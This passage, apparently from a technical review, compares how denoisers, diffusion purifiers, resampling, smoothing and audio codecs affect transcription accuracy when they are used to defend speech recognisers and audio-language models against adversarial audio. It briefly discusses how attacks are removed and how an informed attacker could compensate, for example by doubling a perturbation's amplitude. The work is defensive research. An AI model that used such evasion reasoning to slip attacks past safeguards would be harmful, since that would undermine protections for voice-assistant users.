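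Diffusion purifiers use the same kind of model but add noise of their own first. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced the method for audio under the name AudioPure. The purifier mixes the waveform $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to override the perturbation:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number of steps, $t$, sets the purification strength, because $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. A neural network then estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon$ and removes it one step at a time. With a single step, the output is

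$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_1 - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_1}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_1}}$$

*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) gives the full noise schedule for its version, so the noise levels can be calculated. If the maximum amplitude is 1, one step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two steps 0.017 and five steps 0.039. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, those are signal-to-noise ratios of about 20, 15 and 8 decibels. The network has to fill in whatever this noise masked, and it can get it wrong.

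### MetricGAN+ before four recognisers

Chondhekar and colleagues work at EkaCare, an Indian company that makes software for writing up medical consultations. Computers often suppress noise by default before a program receives the sound, and the researchers wanted to know whether this helped. EkaCare employees acted out consultations, mostly in English, and professionals transcribed 500 of the recordings. The researchers made nine noisy copies of each recording by adding hospital background noise, short noises such as beeps and slamming doors, or white Gaussian noise, at three levels each. Four recognisers transcribed every version with and without noise removal by MetricGAN+: Whisper large-v3, Nvidia's Parakeet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a, which joins Whisper's encoder to a medical language model.

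The error measure was semantic WER, which ignores differences of form, such as that between "5mg" and "five milligrams". It rose in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows results for the loudest background noise and the loudest Gaussian noise.

| Recogniser | Background noise, 10 dB | The same, denoised | Gaussian noise, amplitude 0.017 | The same, denoised |
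|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 22.5% |

On the recordings without added noise, denoising raised semantic WER by 1.32 to 3.19 points. That is about one to three more errors per hundred words, a noticeable loss with no gain in clarity. This result is the most direct measure of the harm to ordinary tasks, because a purifier has to process every request, including those from quiet rooms.

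The Gaussian results are relevant to a common purification method, which adds random noise and then removes it. For Whisper, the loudest Gaussian noise, with an amplitude of 0.017, raised semantic WER by 9.7 points, and denoising raised it by another 34.9, for a total of about 45. An operator with this denoiser would get far more accurate transcripts by adding the noise and leaving it in. Two steps of Kühne and colleagues' diffusion purifier add noise of the same amplitude, so it isn't unrealistically loud for purification.

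But a diffusion purifier might do better, because it trains on exactly the kind of noise it later has to remove. MetricGAN+ learned from speech mixed with everyday noises, and steady white noise was probably unlike most of its training examples. Chondhekar and colleagues tested only this one denoiser and acknowledge that diffusion models may behave differently. They also used synthetic noise, without the echoes of a real ward, and staged consultations. Their 40 results all come from the same 500 conversations and the same denoiser, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be.

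MetricGAN+ gave a similar result on other recordings. On Fela and Mowlaee's commands with background noise at 10 decibels, it raised Whisper's WER from 53.1% to 64.7%. The share of commands whose intent was identified correctly from the clean recording but incorrectly from the noisy one rose from 6.0% without denoising to 18.9% with it. Nearly half of those commands were assigned to two catch-all categories, for greetings and odd remarks, because the transcripts had lost the words that identified the request. Fela and Mowlaee repeated the test with wav2vec2, a recogniser of a different design, and again far more intents changed after denoising.

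Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations. Modern recognisers are trained on huge amounts of noisy speech and can handle noise themselves, so denoising may only remove detail that they use. Denoising also leaves artefacts, such as smeared frequencies and abrupt jumps, which are rare in natural recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier work that split a denoiser's error into leftover noise and artefacts, and found that the artefacts harmed recognition more.

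### SAM-Audio and spectral gating

Denoising with a larger, newer model can also make transcription worse. SAM-Audio, from Meta, extracts whichever sound the user describes, so it acts as a denoiser when given the prompt "speech". *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) tested its smallest version on 929 clips from Bengali travel videos and 824 noisy English clips, using five sizes of Whisper for transcription. Denoising raised the word error rate (WER) for every size in both languages. SAM-Audio brought the waveform closer to the clean original for 72% of the English clips, but Whisper base's WER on the English set roughly doubled, from 10.5% to 21.7%.

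Several of these results say little, because Whisper was failing before SAM-Audio touched the sound. Four of the five sizes had a WER above 100% on the untreated Bengali clips, and two did on the English ones. One of those two was large-v3, normally among the most accurate, at 119%, so something was probably wrong with the set-up. In the four usable comparisons, SAM-Audio added between 9 and 12 points:

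| Recordings and Whisper size | Untreated WER | WER after SAM-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| English, tiny | 16.1% | 26.6% |
| English, base | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| English, medium | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| Bengali, large-v3 | 65.8% | 77.4% |

In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-Audio, spectral gating with Noisereduce added only one or two errors per hundred words on LibriSpeech, compared with 5 to 16 for their mildest white noise. It also lowered the AIR-Bench Chat score less than the white noise did, but the gap was narrower, perhaps because gating removes some of the music and background sound that many of the questions are about.

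Djanibekov and colleagues also used the denoiser more sparingly. The model processes the original recording, and the denoised copy only supplies replacement values for the neurons that react most to noise. Replacing 5% of the neurons in the language model gave a WER of 3.15% on the easier part of LibriSpeech and 5.89% on the harder part, compared with 3.40% and 6.80% for the denoiser alone. The chat score, 6.80, was as good as with no defence. This method takes about three times the computation. Its protection against attacks is also less certain than its small effect on ordinary tasks, because the researchers measured protection using replacement values from the clean, unattacked recording, which an operator would not have.

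### Diffusion purifiers on whole sentences

Kühne and colleagues measured, step by step, how much diffusion purification reduces transcription accuracy. They took 900 English sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and transcribed them with Deep Speech, an open recogniser last released in 2020. They scored character accuracy, which is 100% minus the share of wrong characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript exactly matched the attacker's chosen sentence.

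| Steps | Noise added | Short sentences | Medium | Long | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 78.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 71% to 94% |
| 1 | 0.010 | 72.1% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 0.03% to 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.024 | 58.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 47.5% | 0% |

The first purification step stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered accuracy on harmless sentences by 6 to 12 points. The second stopped the remaining 1.3% or less and lowered accuracy by another 7 to 9 points. Kühne and colleagues recommend two steps because that gives complete protection against this attack, but few operators would think the second step worth the lost accuracy. Further steps kept making transcription of harmless sentences worse without adding protection. The tradeoff would be different against an attacker who prepared for the purifier.

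Deep Speech is a poor guide to current recognisers, though. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* includes a test of one-step AudioPure with Whisper large-v3 on 1,000 LibriSpeech clips. Whisper's WER was 3.88% before purification and 3.20% after, so there is no sign of a loss. Purification is unlikely to have made the speech clearer. A few clips on which Whisper happened to fail only before purification could account for the difference.

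AudioPure did little denoising in this test. White noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.01, gave the same WER, 3.20%. The ratio of speech to distortion was 14.9 decibels with either method, so AudioPure's removal step left nearly all the noise in place. In effect, Whisper was transcribing speech with white noise at an SNR of 15 decibels, which it did without trouble. The ratio also implies that LibriSpeech clips have a typical RMS amplitude of about 0.055. At that amplitude, Djanibekov and colleagues' mildest white noise had an SNR of about 9 decibels if it was Gaussian, which helps explain why it did so much more harm.

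For another purifier in the same study, the researchers trained one network to choose the noise to add and a diffusion model to remove it afterwards. Adding the noise gave a WER of 3.14%. Removing it made the speech much cleaner, raising PESQ from 1.43 to 3.27, but here too the recogniser did worse without the noise, with a WER of 4.83%.

The one-step purifier damages harder speech more. The researchers also ran AudioPure on clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube recordings of celebrities, after attacking the clips to fool a speaker-verification system. VoxCeleb has no transcripts, so they compared Whisper's output with its own transcripts of the untouched clips. The attack alone changed 4.7% of the words, and the attack followed by purification changed 8.6%. Some of these changes may not be errors, and the attacked clips aren't strictly harmless inputs. But the attack wasn't aimed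 at Whisper, so the 3.9-point increase gives a rough idea of what one purification step does to everyday recordings.

### When denoising helps

Older recognisers often benefit from noise removal. De Oliveira and colleagues mixed speech with background noise at −2.5 to 10 decibels, cleaned it with five denoisers, and had people and recognisers transcribe the results. The table gives each transcriber's word accuracy with the denoiser that worked best for it. SGMSE+ is a diffusion model.

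| Transcriber | Noisy speech | Best denoiser | SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec2 | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

Denoising raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for QuartzNet and wav2vec2, which are older designs trained on a smaller amount of noisy speech. Whisper and Parakeet, which were trained on large amounts of noisy speech, did worse with every denoiser. Human listeners also did worse, and they presumably have more practice with noise than with denoising artefacts too. The difference between the models explains much of the disagreement between older and newer studies. Developers should therefore not test a purifier with a small recogniser trained on clean speech, because the purifier may improve that recogniser's accuracy but reduce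 the assistant's.

Denoising can help even a newer recogniser when recordings are very poor. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared competing denoisers on 900 recordings in six languages, with up to five kinds of damage at once, including noise, echo, clipping and lost data. The best system, which was predictive, raised character accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8%. A purely generative system lowered it to 67.9%, although human listeners gave its English output the highest quality rating. Chhaglani and colleagues used a diffusion model to denoise a small set of very noisy clips, which reduced the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 51% to 44%. The WER fell to 37% when they denoised each clip five times and kept the version most like the others. Most requests to a voice assistant are much clearer than these recordings, so a purifier usually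 has little to repair.

Mixing some of the original sound back in also helps. *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separated speech from other sounds, blended the result half and half with the untreated recording, and gave the blend to three audio-language models. With background sound 10 decibels louder than the speech, Qwen3-Omni's WER fell from 20.4% to 18.6%, and Audio Flamingo 3's from 27.5% to 25.4%. On speech with no background sound, no model's WER changed by more than 0.07 points. The blending seems to matter a good deal, because SE-Mamba lowered Audio Flamingo 3's WER at every noise level here, although it was one of the denoisers that made Whisper and Parakeet worse in de Oliveira and colleagues' test. SAM-Audio mostly raised Audio Flamingo 3's WER, but by at most 1.3 points.

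A purifier can't take full advantage of this, because blending in the original audio also brings back some of the attacker's perturbation. Even if the denoiser removed the perturbation completely, the blend would contain it at half its amplitude, only 6 decibels quieter. That reduction may be enough to break a fragile attack, but an attacker who knew about the blending could double the perturbation's amplitude to compensate. Yin and colleagues did not test any attacks.

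An older remedy is to train the denoiser together with the recogniser. The denoiser then learns to keep the details that help recognition, even if the result sounds worse to a person. Islam and colleagues cite an echo canceller tuned with a recogniser that cut WER by up to 57% relative to conventional methods. The operator of a voice assistant controls both programs and could do the same. But ordinary joint training does not teach the denoiser to remove attacks, and it might teach it to preserve the details that attackers exploit. The training would also have to include attacked recordings.

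### Speakers who lose more

Noise removal can reduce transcription accuracy far more for people with unusual speech than for the average user. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, de Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested Noisereduce and two diffusion denoisers on recordings of people with dysarthria, a weakness or paralysis of the speech muscles caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper and counted the wrong characters.

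Denoising isolated words with Noisereduce lowered the character error rate from 85.6% to 77.2% in one collection and from 165.2% to 104.5% in another. Noisereduce did better than either diffusion model. De Groot and colleagues suggest that less noise makes weak sounds easier to pick out. But the transcripts were still useless, and much of the improvement in the second collection, where the error rate was above 100%, may come from less invented text.

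On whole sentences, which are closer to what people say to an assistant, the effect reversed. The gating program Noisereduce raised the error rate from 22.7% to 38.2% for speakers with dysarthria, and from 1.3% to 1.4% for speakers without it. The diffusion models did slightly worse, at about 40% for speakers with dysarthria. In Djanibekov and colleagues' test on audiobook speech, Noisereduce added only one or two errors per hundred words. An operator who relied on that test would conclude that the program was nearly harmless, and would make the assistant much worse for some of the people who most need to control devices by voice.

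Denoising may also disadvantage other groups. Chondhekar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rai and colleagues in which denoising introduced or amplified demographic biases in speech recognition. In Saijo and colleagues' challenge, the purely generative system did markedly worse on Japanese, which was missing from its training data, while the predictive systems' performance varied fairly little between languages. A generative denoiser fills gaps with speech sounds from its training data, so speakers of languages and dialects missing from that data are most likely to have their words replaced.

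Retraining the recogniser on denoised speech can remove most of the errors that denoising adds. De Groot and colleagues trained one version of Whisper further on original recordings of speakers with and without dysarthria, and another on the same recordings denoised with Noisereduce. In the collection that includes sentences, the average error rate for speakers with dysarthria was 19.3% with the original sound and 20.1% with the denoised sound. Before this training, denoising had raised their error rate by 9 percentage points. The diffusion models still did more harm to those with the most severe dysarthria, whose error rate was 30.0% with the original sound, 32.4% with one diffusion model and 38.4% with the other.

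## Compression, resampling and smoothing: effects on transcription

Resampling, smoothing and compression simplify a recording without identifying which parts are noise. On clear speech, mild settings usually add few transcription errors. Errors rise steeply at very low bitrates, and seem to rise sooner when people are speaking across a room or in conversation.

### Resampling and smoothing

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. A purifier that reduces 16,000 samples a second to 14,000 must therefore first filter out everything above 7,000 hertz, or those frequencies would turn into false lower ones. Converting back to 16,000 samples a second gives the model the format it needs but can't restore the missing sound. Roughly the top six bands of a 128-band spectrogram are left blank. The filtering removes part of the hiss in "s" and "f" but almost nothing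 from vowels.

Smoothing replaces each reading with the average of neighbouring ones. With a window of two readings, the output is $y_n = (x_n + x_{n-1})/2$. If the input is a pure tone of frequency $f$ and the sampling rate is $R$, adding the two cosines gives

$$y_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi f n}{R} + \cos\frac{2\pi f (n-1)}{R}\right] = \cos\frac{\pi f}{R}\,\cos\frac{2\pi f (n-\frac{1}{2})}{R}$$

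The tone keeps its frequency $f$ but is delayed by half the interval between readings, and its amplitude is multiplied by $\cos(\pi f/R)$. At $R = 16{,}000$ readings a second, a tone of 1,000 hertz loses less than 0.2 decibels. The factor falls to 0.71 at 4,000 hertz, a cut of 3 decibels, then to 0.195 at 7,000 hertz, a cut of 14 decibels, and reaches zero at 8,000 hertz.

Smoothing of this kind destroys very little information, because it turns each frequency down by a fixed amount. An inverse filter could undo it almost completely, except close to 8,000 hertz. If a model makes more errors on smoothed speech, it is probably because its training included few recordings this muffled. Further training on smoothed speech should then recover most of the lost accuracy.

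Recognisers can stay accurate after a much larger loss of treble than this. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, removed everything above 3,400 hertz from Hindi speech, as a narrowband phone line does. Two recognisers, one of them a Hindi version of Whisper large-v3, stayed close to their original accuracy. GSM, an old mobile phone codec with a similarly narrow band, consistently made them less accurate. Basu and colleagues attribute this to both the narrow band and GSM's coarse coding, but their narrowband result suggests that the coding causes most of the drop in accuracy.

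In a separate test, resampling the speech to 4,000 or 8,000 samples a second caused a moderate loss of accuracy. Using neural networks to rebuild the missing high frequencies made the speech sound better but raised the word error rate (WER) further. An operator who purifies by resampling should probably not try to restore those frequencies.

Basu and colleagues also rounded the amplitude readings more coarsely, as some early defences for speech recognisers do. Accuracy held up at 10 to 12 bits per reading and fell sharply at 8 bits and below. If amplitudes run from −1 to 1, 8-bit readings are spaced about 0.008 apart. Any sound that stays within half a step of zero is rounded to silence, so weak consonants in a quiet recording can vanish.

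### Jin and colleagues' comparison

Jin and colleagues used the same models and recordings to test smoothing with a window of size 2, resampling to 14,000 readings a second and back, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise gives typical LibriSpeech clips a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 decibels. They measured WER on 500 LibriSpeech clips and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 score answers to 800 speech questions from AIR-Bench Chat.

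| Model and measure | Unaltered | Noise | Smoothing | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, WER | 6.85% | 12.14% | 8.72% | 7.85% |
| Lyra-Base, WER | 9.03% | 10.99% | 9.23% | 9.10% |
| Qwen2-Audio, chat score | 6.25 | 5.65 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Lyra-Base, chat score | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.83 |
| LLaMA-Omni, chat score | 4.95 | 4.67 | 4.87 | 4.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, chat score | 7.26 | 7.27 | 7.23 | 7.28 |

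For Qwen2-Audio, noise added 5.3 errors per hundred words, smoothing 1.9 and resampling 1.0. This order makes sense, because noise can mask weak consonants at any frequency, while the other two methods mostly affect high frequencies that carry little speech. (If "size 2" means two readings on each side, the average covers five readings and removes 3,200 hertz completely. Smoothing would then be a much stronger purifier than the two-reading version.)

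The smaller differences are uncertain. At about 20 words per clip, 500 clips contain about 10,000 words, so resampling added about 100 errors. Jin and colleagues ran each test once, and a few clips on which the model repeated itself or answered the speaker instead of transcribing could account for that many. Their WER for unaltered speech, 6.85%, is also oddly high, since Djanibekov and colleagues measured 5.25% for the same model on the harder part of LibriSpeech. The prompt or the scoring may have added errors unrelated to purification.

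Qwen2-Audio's chat score fell by 0.60 with noise, 0.70 with smoothing and 0.40 with resampling. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two averages of 800 answers has a standard error of 0.1. All three drops are then much larger than chance in the choice of questions would explain, but the 0.10 gap between noise and smoothing is not. The drop with resampling is surprisingly large, given that resampling barely changed the transcripts. Resampling may have removed something the model uses to answer but not to transcribe. The model's answers may also vary from run to run.

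### Whether newer models lose less

Qwen2.5-Omni's chat score changed by no more than 0.03 with any of the three methods. It also copes with background noise much better than Qwen2-Audio, so the result is believable. But the age of the model doesn't fully explain the difference. LLaMA-Omni and Lyra-Base date from the same year as Qwen2-Audio, and smoothing and resampling hardly affected them either. LLaMA-Omni's score fell clearly only with noise, by 0.28. Lyra-Base's WER rose by 2 points with noise and by 0.2 or less with the other methods. (Its steady chat score means little, because a model that scores 2.8 out of 10 on clean speech has little left to lose.)

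Qwen2-Audio therefore seems unusually fragile. Its encoder comes from Whisper, which showed no loss on LibriSpeech with white noise of the same amplitude, so the fragility probably comes from later training or the language model. This is another reason to think measurements on Qwen2-Audio overstate the loss for other models.

The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is still limited. Jin and colleagues didn't publish a word error rate for it, and a steady chat score doesn't rule out misheard names and numbers, because a language model can often give a good answer from the gist of a question. The tests also didn't include either of the model's two successors.

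Both tests also used favourable recordings. LibriSpeech's audiobooks come from MP3 files, which may already have lost some of their highest frequencies, so cutting the treble may damage them less than it would an uncompressed recording. The 800 chat questions were all about speech, so the score would not have shown any harm to music or background sound.

### What MP3, AAC and Opus discard

Uncompressed speech usually takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), which is 16,000 readings a second at 16 bits each. MP3 reduces this by splitting the sound into narrow frequency bands and using a model of human hearing to estimate how much error a listener would miss in each. A loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so MP3 can store those sounds coarsely or drop them. At low bitrates, it has to round the values so coarsely that the errors exceed the estimated limits and become audible. *Charting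 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) explains that AAC, a later design, works similarly but with finer frequency bands.

Opus, which is common in internet calls, can instead predict each reading from the ones before it:

$$\hat{x}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,x_{n-i}$$

According to Low's *A Comparative Study of Audio Compression Algorithms* (2023), this method suits speech because the weights $a_i$ describe the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. These resonances change slowly, so the codec can send a few weights along with a coarse version of the prediction error. Opus uses this method mainly at low bitrates. At 64 kbps and above, Opus relies mostly on a frequency-band method, and at 32 kbps it often combines the two (*Tracing the Origins*, 2026).

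Researchers became interested in MP3 as a purifier because it discards sound that people can't hear, and an attacker may hide a perturbation in that sound to keep it unnoticed. MP3 would then remove the perturbation too. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) attributes this idea to Schönherr and colleagues and tests it. However, recognisers process sound differently from people and might also rely on some of what MP3 discards.

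### Errors at conventional bitrates

Compressing speech to as low as about 32 kbps seems to have little effect on how accurately recognisers transcribe it. Kim, Hong and An (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Audio Quality on STT in Unstable Network Conditions*, compressed noisy Korean speech with MP3 at 32, 64, 128 and 192 kbps and transcribed it with the base version of Whisper. When the recording had at least 16,000 samples a second, Whisper got between 24% and 27% of characters wrong at every bitrate. MP3 at 32 kbps does alter the sound enough for the classifier in *Tracing the Origins* to identify that bitrate almost perfectly, though it often confused 96 kbps with 128. However, the noise in the Korean recordings already caused so many errors that it may have hidden a small loss that would be visible on clearer speech.

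Opus compression barely affects the transcription of clear speech until the bitrate is very low. *NoLACE* (2023) measured its effect on the clean part of LibriSpeech with a large conformer, a common type of recogniser. At 6 kbps the WER was 3.08%, about one point above the result for uncompressed speech. It fell to 2.15% at the next bitrate tested and then to almost exactly the uncompressed level. Basu and colleagues also found only a marginal loss from Opus with their two Hindi recognisers, though they don't give the bitrate. None of these studies measured AAC.

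Two small neural networks, LACE and NoLACE, clean up the sound as Opus decodes it. At 6 kbps, they reduced the WER to 2.46% and 2.56%, removing about half of the errors that compression had added. A third method, which used a neural network to regenerate the speech from the Opus data, raised the WER to 3.26%.

Compression does more harm to speech recorded from across a room. Khare, Sundaram and Wu (2020), in *Multi-channel Acoustic Modeling using Mixed Bitrate OPUS Compression*, tested Opus on distant speech at Amazon and found that compressing to 16 kbps raised WER by 12.6% relative to uncompressed audio. If the WER had been 10%, that would be about 1.3 extra errors per hundred words. The same bitrate should have almost no effect on an audiobook. Training the recogniser on a mixture of bitrates recovered up to half of the loss. The loss is probably smaller with today's stronger recognisers,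 but this is the only one of the measurements that used speech recorded the way a smart speaker records it.

Training on compressed speech seems to do little harm in itself. *GigaSpeech* (2021), which introduced a collection of 10,000 hours of transcribed English, found that compressing the training recordings with Opus at 32 kbps raised a recogniser's word error rate by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Compression can reduce errors on noisy recordings. In Low's tests of commercial recognition services from 2023, several codecs improved the transcripts of speech with simulated background noise. Low suggests this is because the codecs suppress some of the noise. Newer recognisers may gain less, since noise removal now tends to make their transcripts worse.

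At very low bitrates, conventional codecs can add more transcription errors than the attack they are meant to stop. Prescott and colleagues added a faint perturbation to read speech, which raised the WER of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 from 3.9% to 10.1%. Compressing the attacked clips raised it further, to 17.5% with MP3 at 8 kbps and 16.7% with Opus at 4.5 kbps.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec works with learned patterns instead of a model of hearing. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector and sends only the numbers of the matching codebook entries. A decoder network then generates sound from those entries. The bitrate is

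$$B = F \cdot N \cdot \log_2 K$$

where $F$ is the number of vectors per second, $N$ the number of codebooks and $K$ the number of entries in each. BigCodec, for instance, has a single codebook of 8,192 entries, so each choice takes 13 bits. At 80 choices a second, its bitrate is 1.04 kbps, less than a two-hundredth of the uncompressed rate.

Anything that the chosen entries can't represent is lost, which is why these codecs are attractive as purifiers. Like a generative denoiser, the decoder fills the gaps with plausible sound, which may include the wrong consonant. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives error rates for several codecs on the clean part of LibriSpeech:

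| Codec | Bitrate | WER |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, 24 kHz version | 24 kbps | 5.01% |
| DAC, 16 kHz version | 6 kbps | 5.25% |
| Mimi | 1.1 kbps | 5.52% |
| BigCodec | 1.04 kbps | 7.77% |
| WavTokenizer, 75 vectors a second | 0.9 kbps | 11.37% |

The first row is probably close to the result for uncompressed speech. Compared with that row, Mimi added only half an error per hundred words, while BigCodec added almost three at nearly the same bitrate, so a codec's design matters as much as its bitrate. Mimi's developers built it for spoken dialogue, with very few vectors per second, and it evidently preserves the words. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) reports WERs of 2.46% to 2.75% for three other low-bitrate codecs that preserve speech content, but it used a different recogniser, so these figures aren't comparable with the table's.

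Within one codec design, transcription accuracy falls faster as the bitrate gets lower. *NanoCodec* (2025) trained the same codec at several bitrates and found that the share of wrong characters was 2.4% at 1.78 kbps, 3.6% at 1.1 kbps and 6.5% at 0.8 kbps. At 0.6 kbps, mispronounced words became much more frequent. Sound quality and likeness to the original voice declined less than the accuracy of the words, so an operator who chose the bitrate by listening would probably set it too low.

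Prescott and colleagues passed the same attacked clips through EnCodec, DAC and Mimi at a moderate bitrate, about 4.5 kbps, and the WER of wav2vec 2.0 fell from 10.1% to between 5.2% and 6.3%. Its WER on clean, uncompressed speech was 3.9%. Unless the attack made transcription easier, these codecs add at most roughly 1.3 to 2.4 errors per hundred words of clear read speech. They do far better than MP3 or Opus at similar bitrates.

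*Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (Ivry, 2026) is the closest test of a codec with an audio-language model. It passed recordings through EnCodec before Qwen2-Audio answered multiple-choice questions about them. At 3 kbps, errors on about 2,000 speech questions rose by only 0.45 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.8, while errors on questions about other sounds rose by about 5 points. At 12 kbps, errors overall rose by 0.6 points for Qwen2-Audio and 0.5 for a newer model, MiniCPM-o, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. So even the fragile Qwen2-Audio can answer questions about compressed speech, at least when it is given a list of possible answers.

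The choice of codec matters more when the original recording is noisy. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) tested codecs on speech with background noise, white noise and echo. DAC at its highest bitrate degraded the least, and SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec degraded much more. A codec has to represent the noise along with the speech, and if its codebooks have no good match for the mixture, the decoder may produce a different speech sound.

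### African-accented conversation

Most neural codecs are trained mainly on Western English, so they may represent other accents less accurately. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested seven neural codecs on 49 recordings of conversations in African-accented English. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the codecs' output, and its word error rate on the uncompressed recordings was 17.3%.

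| Codec | Bitrate | WER |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 24 kbps | 29.2% |
| DAC | 16 kbps | 28.3% |
| DAC | 8 kbps | 29.7% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbps | 29.4% |
| EnCodec | 12 kbps | 30.3% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 32.5% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 37.3% |
| SemantiCodec | 1.40 kbps | 35.9% |
| SemantiCodec | 0.63 kbps | 47.1% |
| SemantiCodec | 0.31 kbps | 76.2% |

It is hard to believe that even the gentlest compression added 11 errors per hundred words. Tripling DAC's bitrate brought almost no improvement, although a loss caused by compression should shrink as the bitrate rises. The share of wrong characters was also nearly as high as the WER, at 25.5% for DAC's best setting. Misheard words usually have some of their letters right, so a figure this high suggests that whole words or passages were missing from the transcripts or added to them. In a second test by Okocha and Grant, again with 49 recordings and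 the same recogniser, DAC at 8 kbps had a WER of 21.2% instead of 29.7%. Some other difference in how they prepared or transcribed the recordings probably accounts for much of the gap.

Comparisons between bitrates of the same codec are more trustworthy, because any such problem should affect them all about equally. Compared with 24 kbps, EnCodec added 1 error per hundred words at 12 kbps, 3 at 6 kbps and 8 at 3 kbps. Ivry found almost no loss on speech questions at 3 kbps, so the conversational speech used here, the stricter test or both make a large difference.

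The study can't show which accents lose most because Okocha and Grant combine the conversations' six accents in a single average. They have no comparison recordings from speakers outside Africa, and they don't claim that African speakers lose more than others. Conversation is also harder to compress than read speech. In their tests, the intelligibility measure STOI averaged 0.71 after compression for the conversations and 0.85 for recordings of names and short phrases.

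Automatic ratings of sound quality again predicted transcription accuracy poorly. One version of WavTokenizer had the best score on NISQA, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording, but its WER was 68.5%. Errors in vocal pitch predicted transcription errors much better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

### Adapting the codec

Okocha and Grant recovered most of the loss by training DAC further on 35 hours of African-accented speech from other speakers, leaving the recogniser unchanged. They used LoRA, training a small set of additional weights while keeping the codec's original ones fixed. The table shows the results at 8 kbps.

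| Recogniser | Uncompressed | Original DAC | LoRA in the encoder | LoRA throughout | Retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 17.3% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| Parakeet | 11.4% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 11.5% |

Training about 1% of the DAC codec's weights, all in the encoder, removed 87% of the errors that compression had added to Whisper's transcripts and nearly all of those added to Parakeet's. Training more of the codec worked less well for Whisper, but with only 49 recordings these differences could be due to chance. DAC was already one of the best codecs before this training, and Okocha and Grant chose it because it adapts most reliably, so the worst codecs may not recover as much.

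Compression added only about one error per hundred words to Parakeet's transcripts, a quarter of what it added to Whisper's on the same speech. An operator may therefore gain as much from choosing a different recogniser as from adapting the codec. Adapting the codec might also preserve more of an attacker's perturbation, as with a denoiser trained together with its recogniser. Okocha and Grant did not test the adapted codec against attacks.

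## Emotion, speaker identity and other voice cues

A purifier can preserve every word of a request and still remove much of what else the speaker's voice conveyed, such as emotion, age, accent, voice quality and laughter. Researchers call these paralinguistic cues. "I'm fine" has the same transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. Speech recognisers learn to ignore most of these cues, so the word error rate (WER) may hardly change when a purifier removes them.

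### Where the cues are in the sound

Pitch comes from the vocal folds, which open and close roughly 100 to 250 times a second in adult speech. Its rise and fall over a second or so can turn a statement into a question or make a sentence sound excited. Loudness and speaking rate vary over similar periods. English words depend much more on the resonances of the throat and mouth than on pitch, so a sentence spoken in a monotone is still intelligible. Pitch remains fairly easy to detect in noise because each vowel contains a series of strong harmonics at multiples of the basic frequency.

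Voice quality is more fragile. In a breathy voice, air leaking through the vocal folds adds a faint hiss between the harmonics. In a whisper, the folds don't vibrate, so the whole sound is hiss. White noise can mask this hiss, and a denoiser may remove it along with the background noise. Sighs, sniffs and breaths are at risk for the same reason. Laughter is louder and partly voiced, so more of it should survive.

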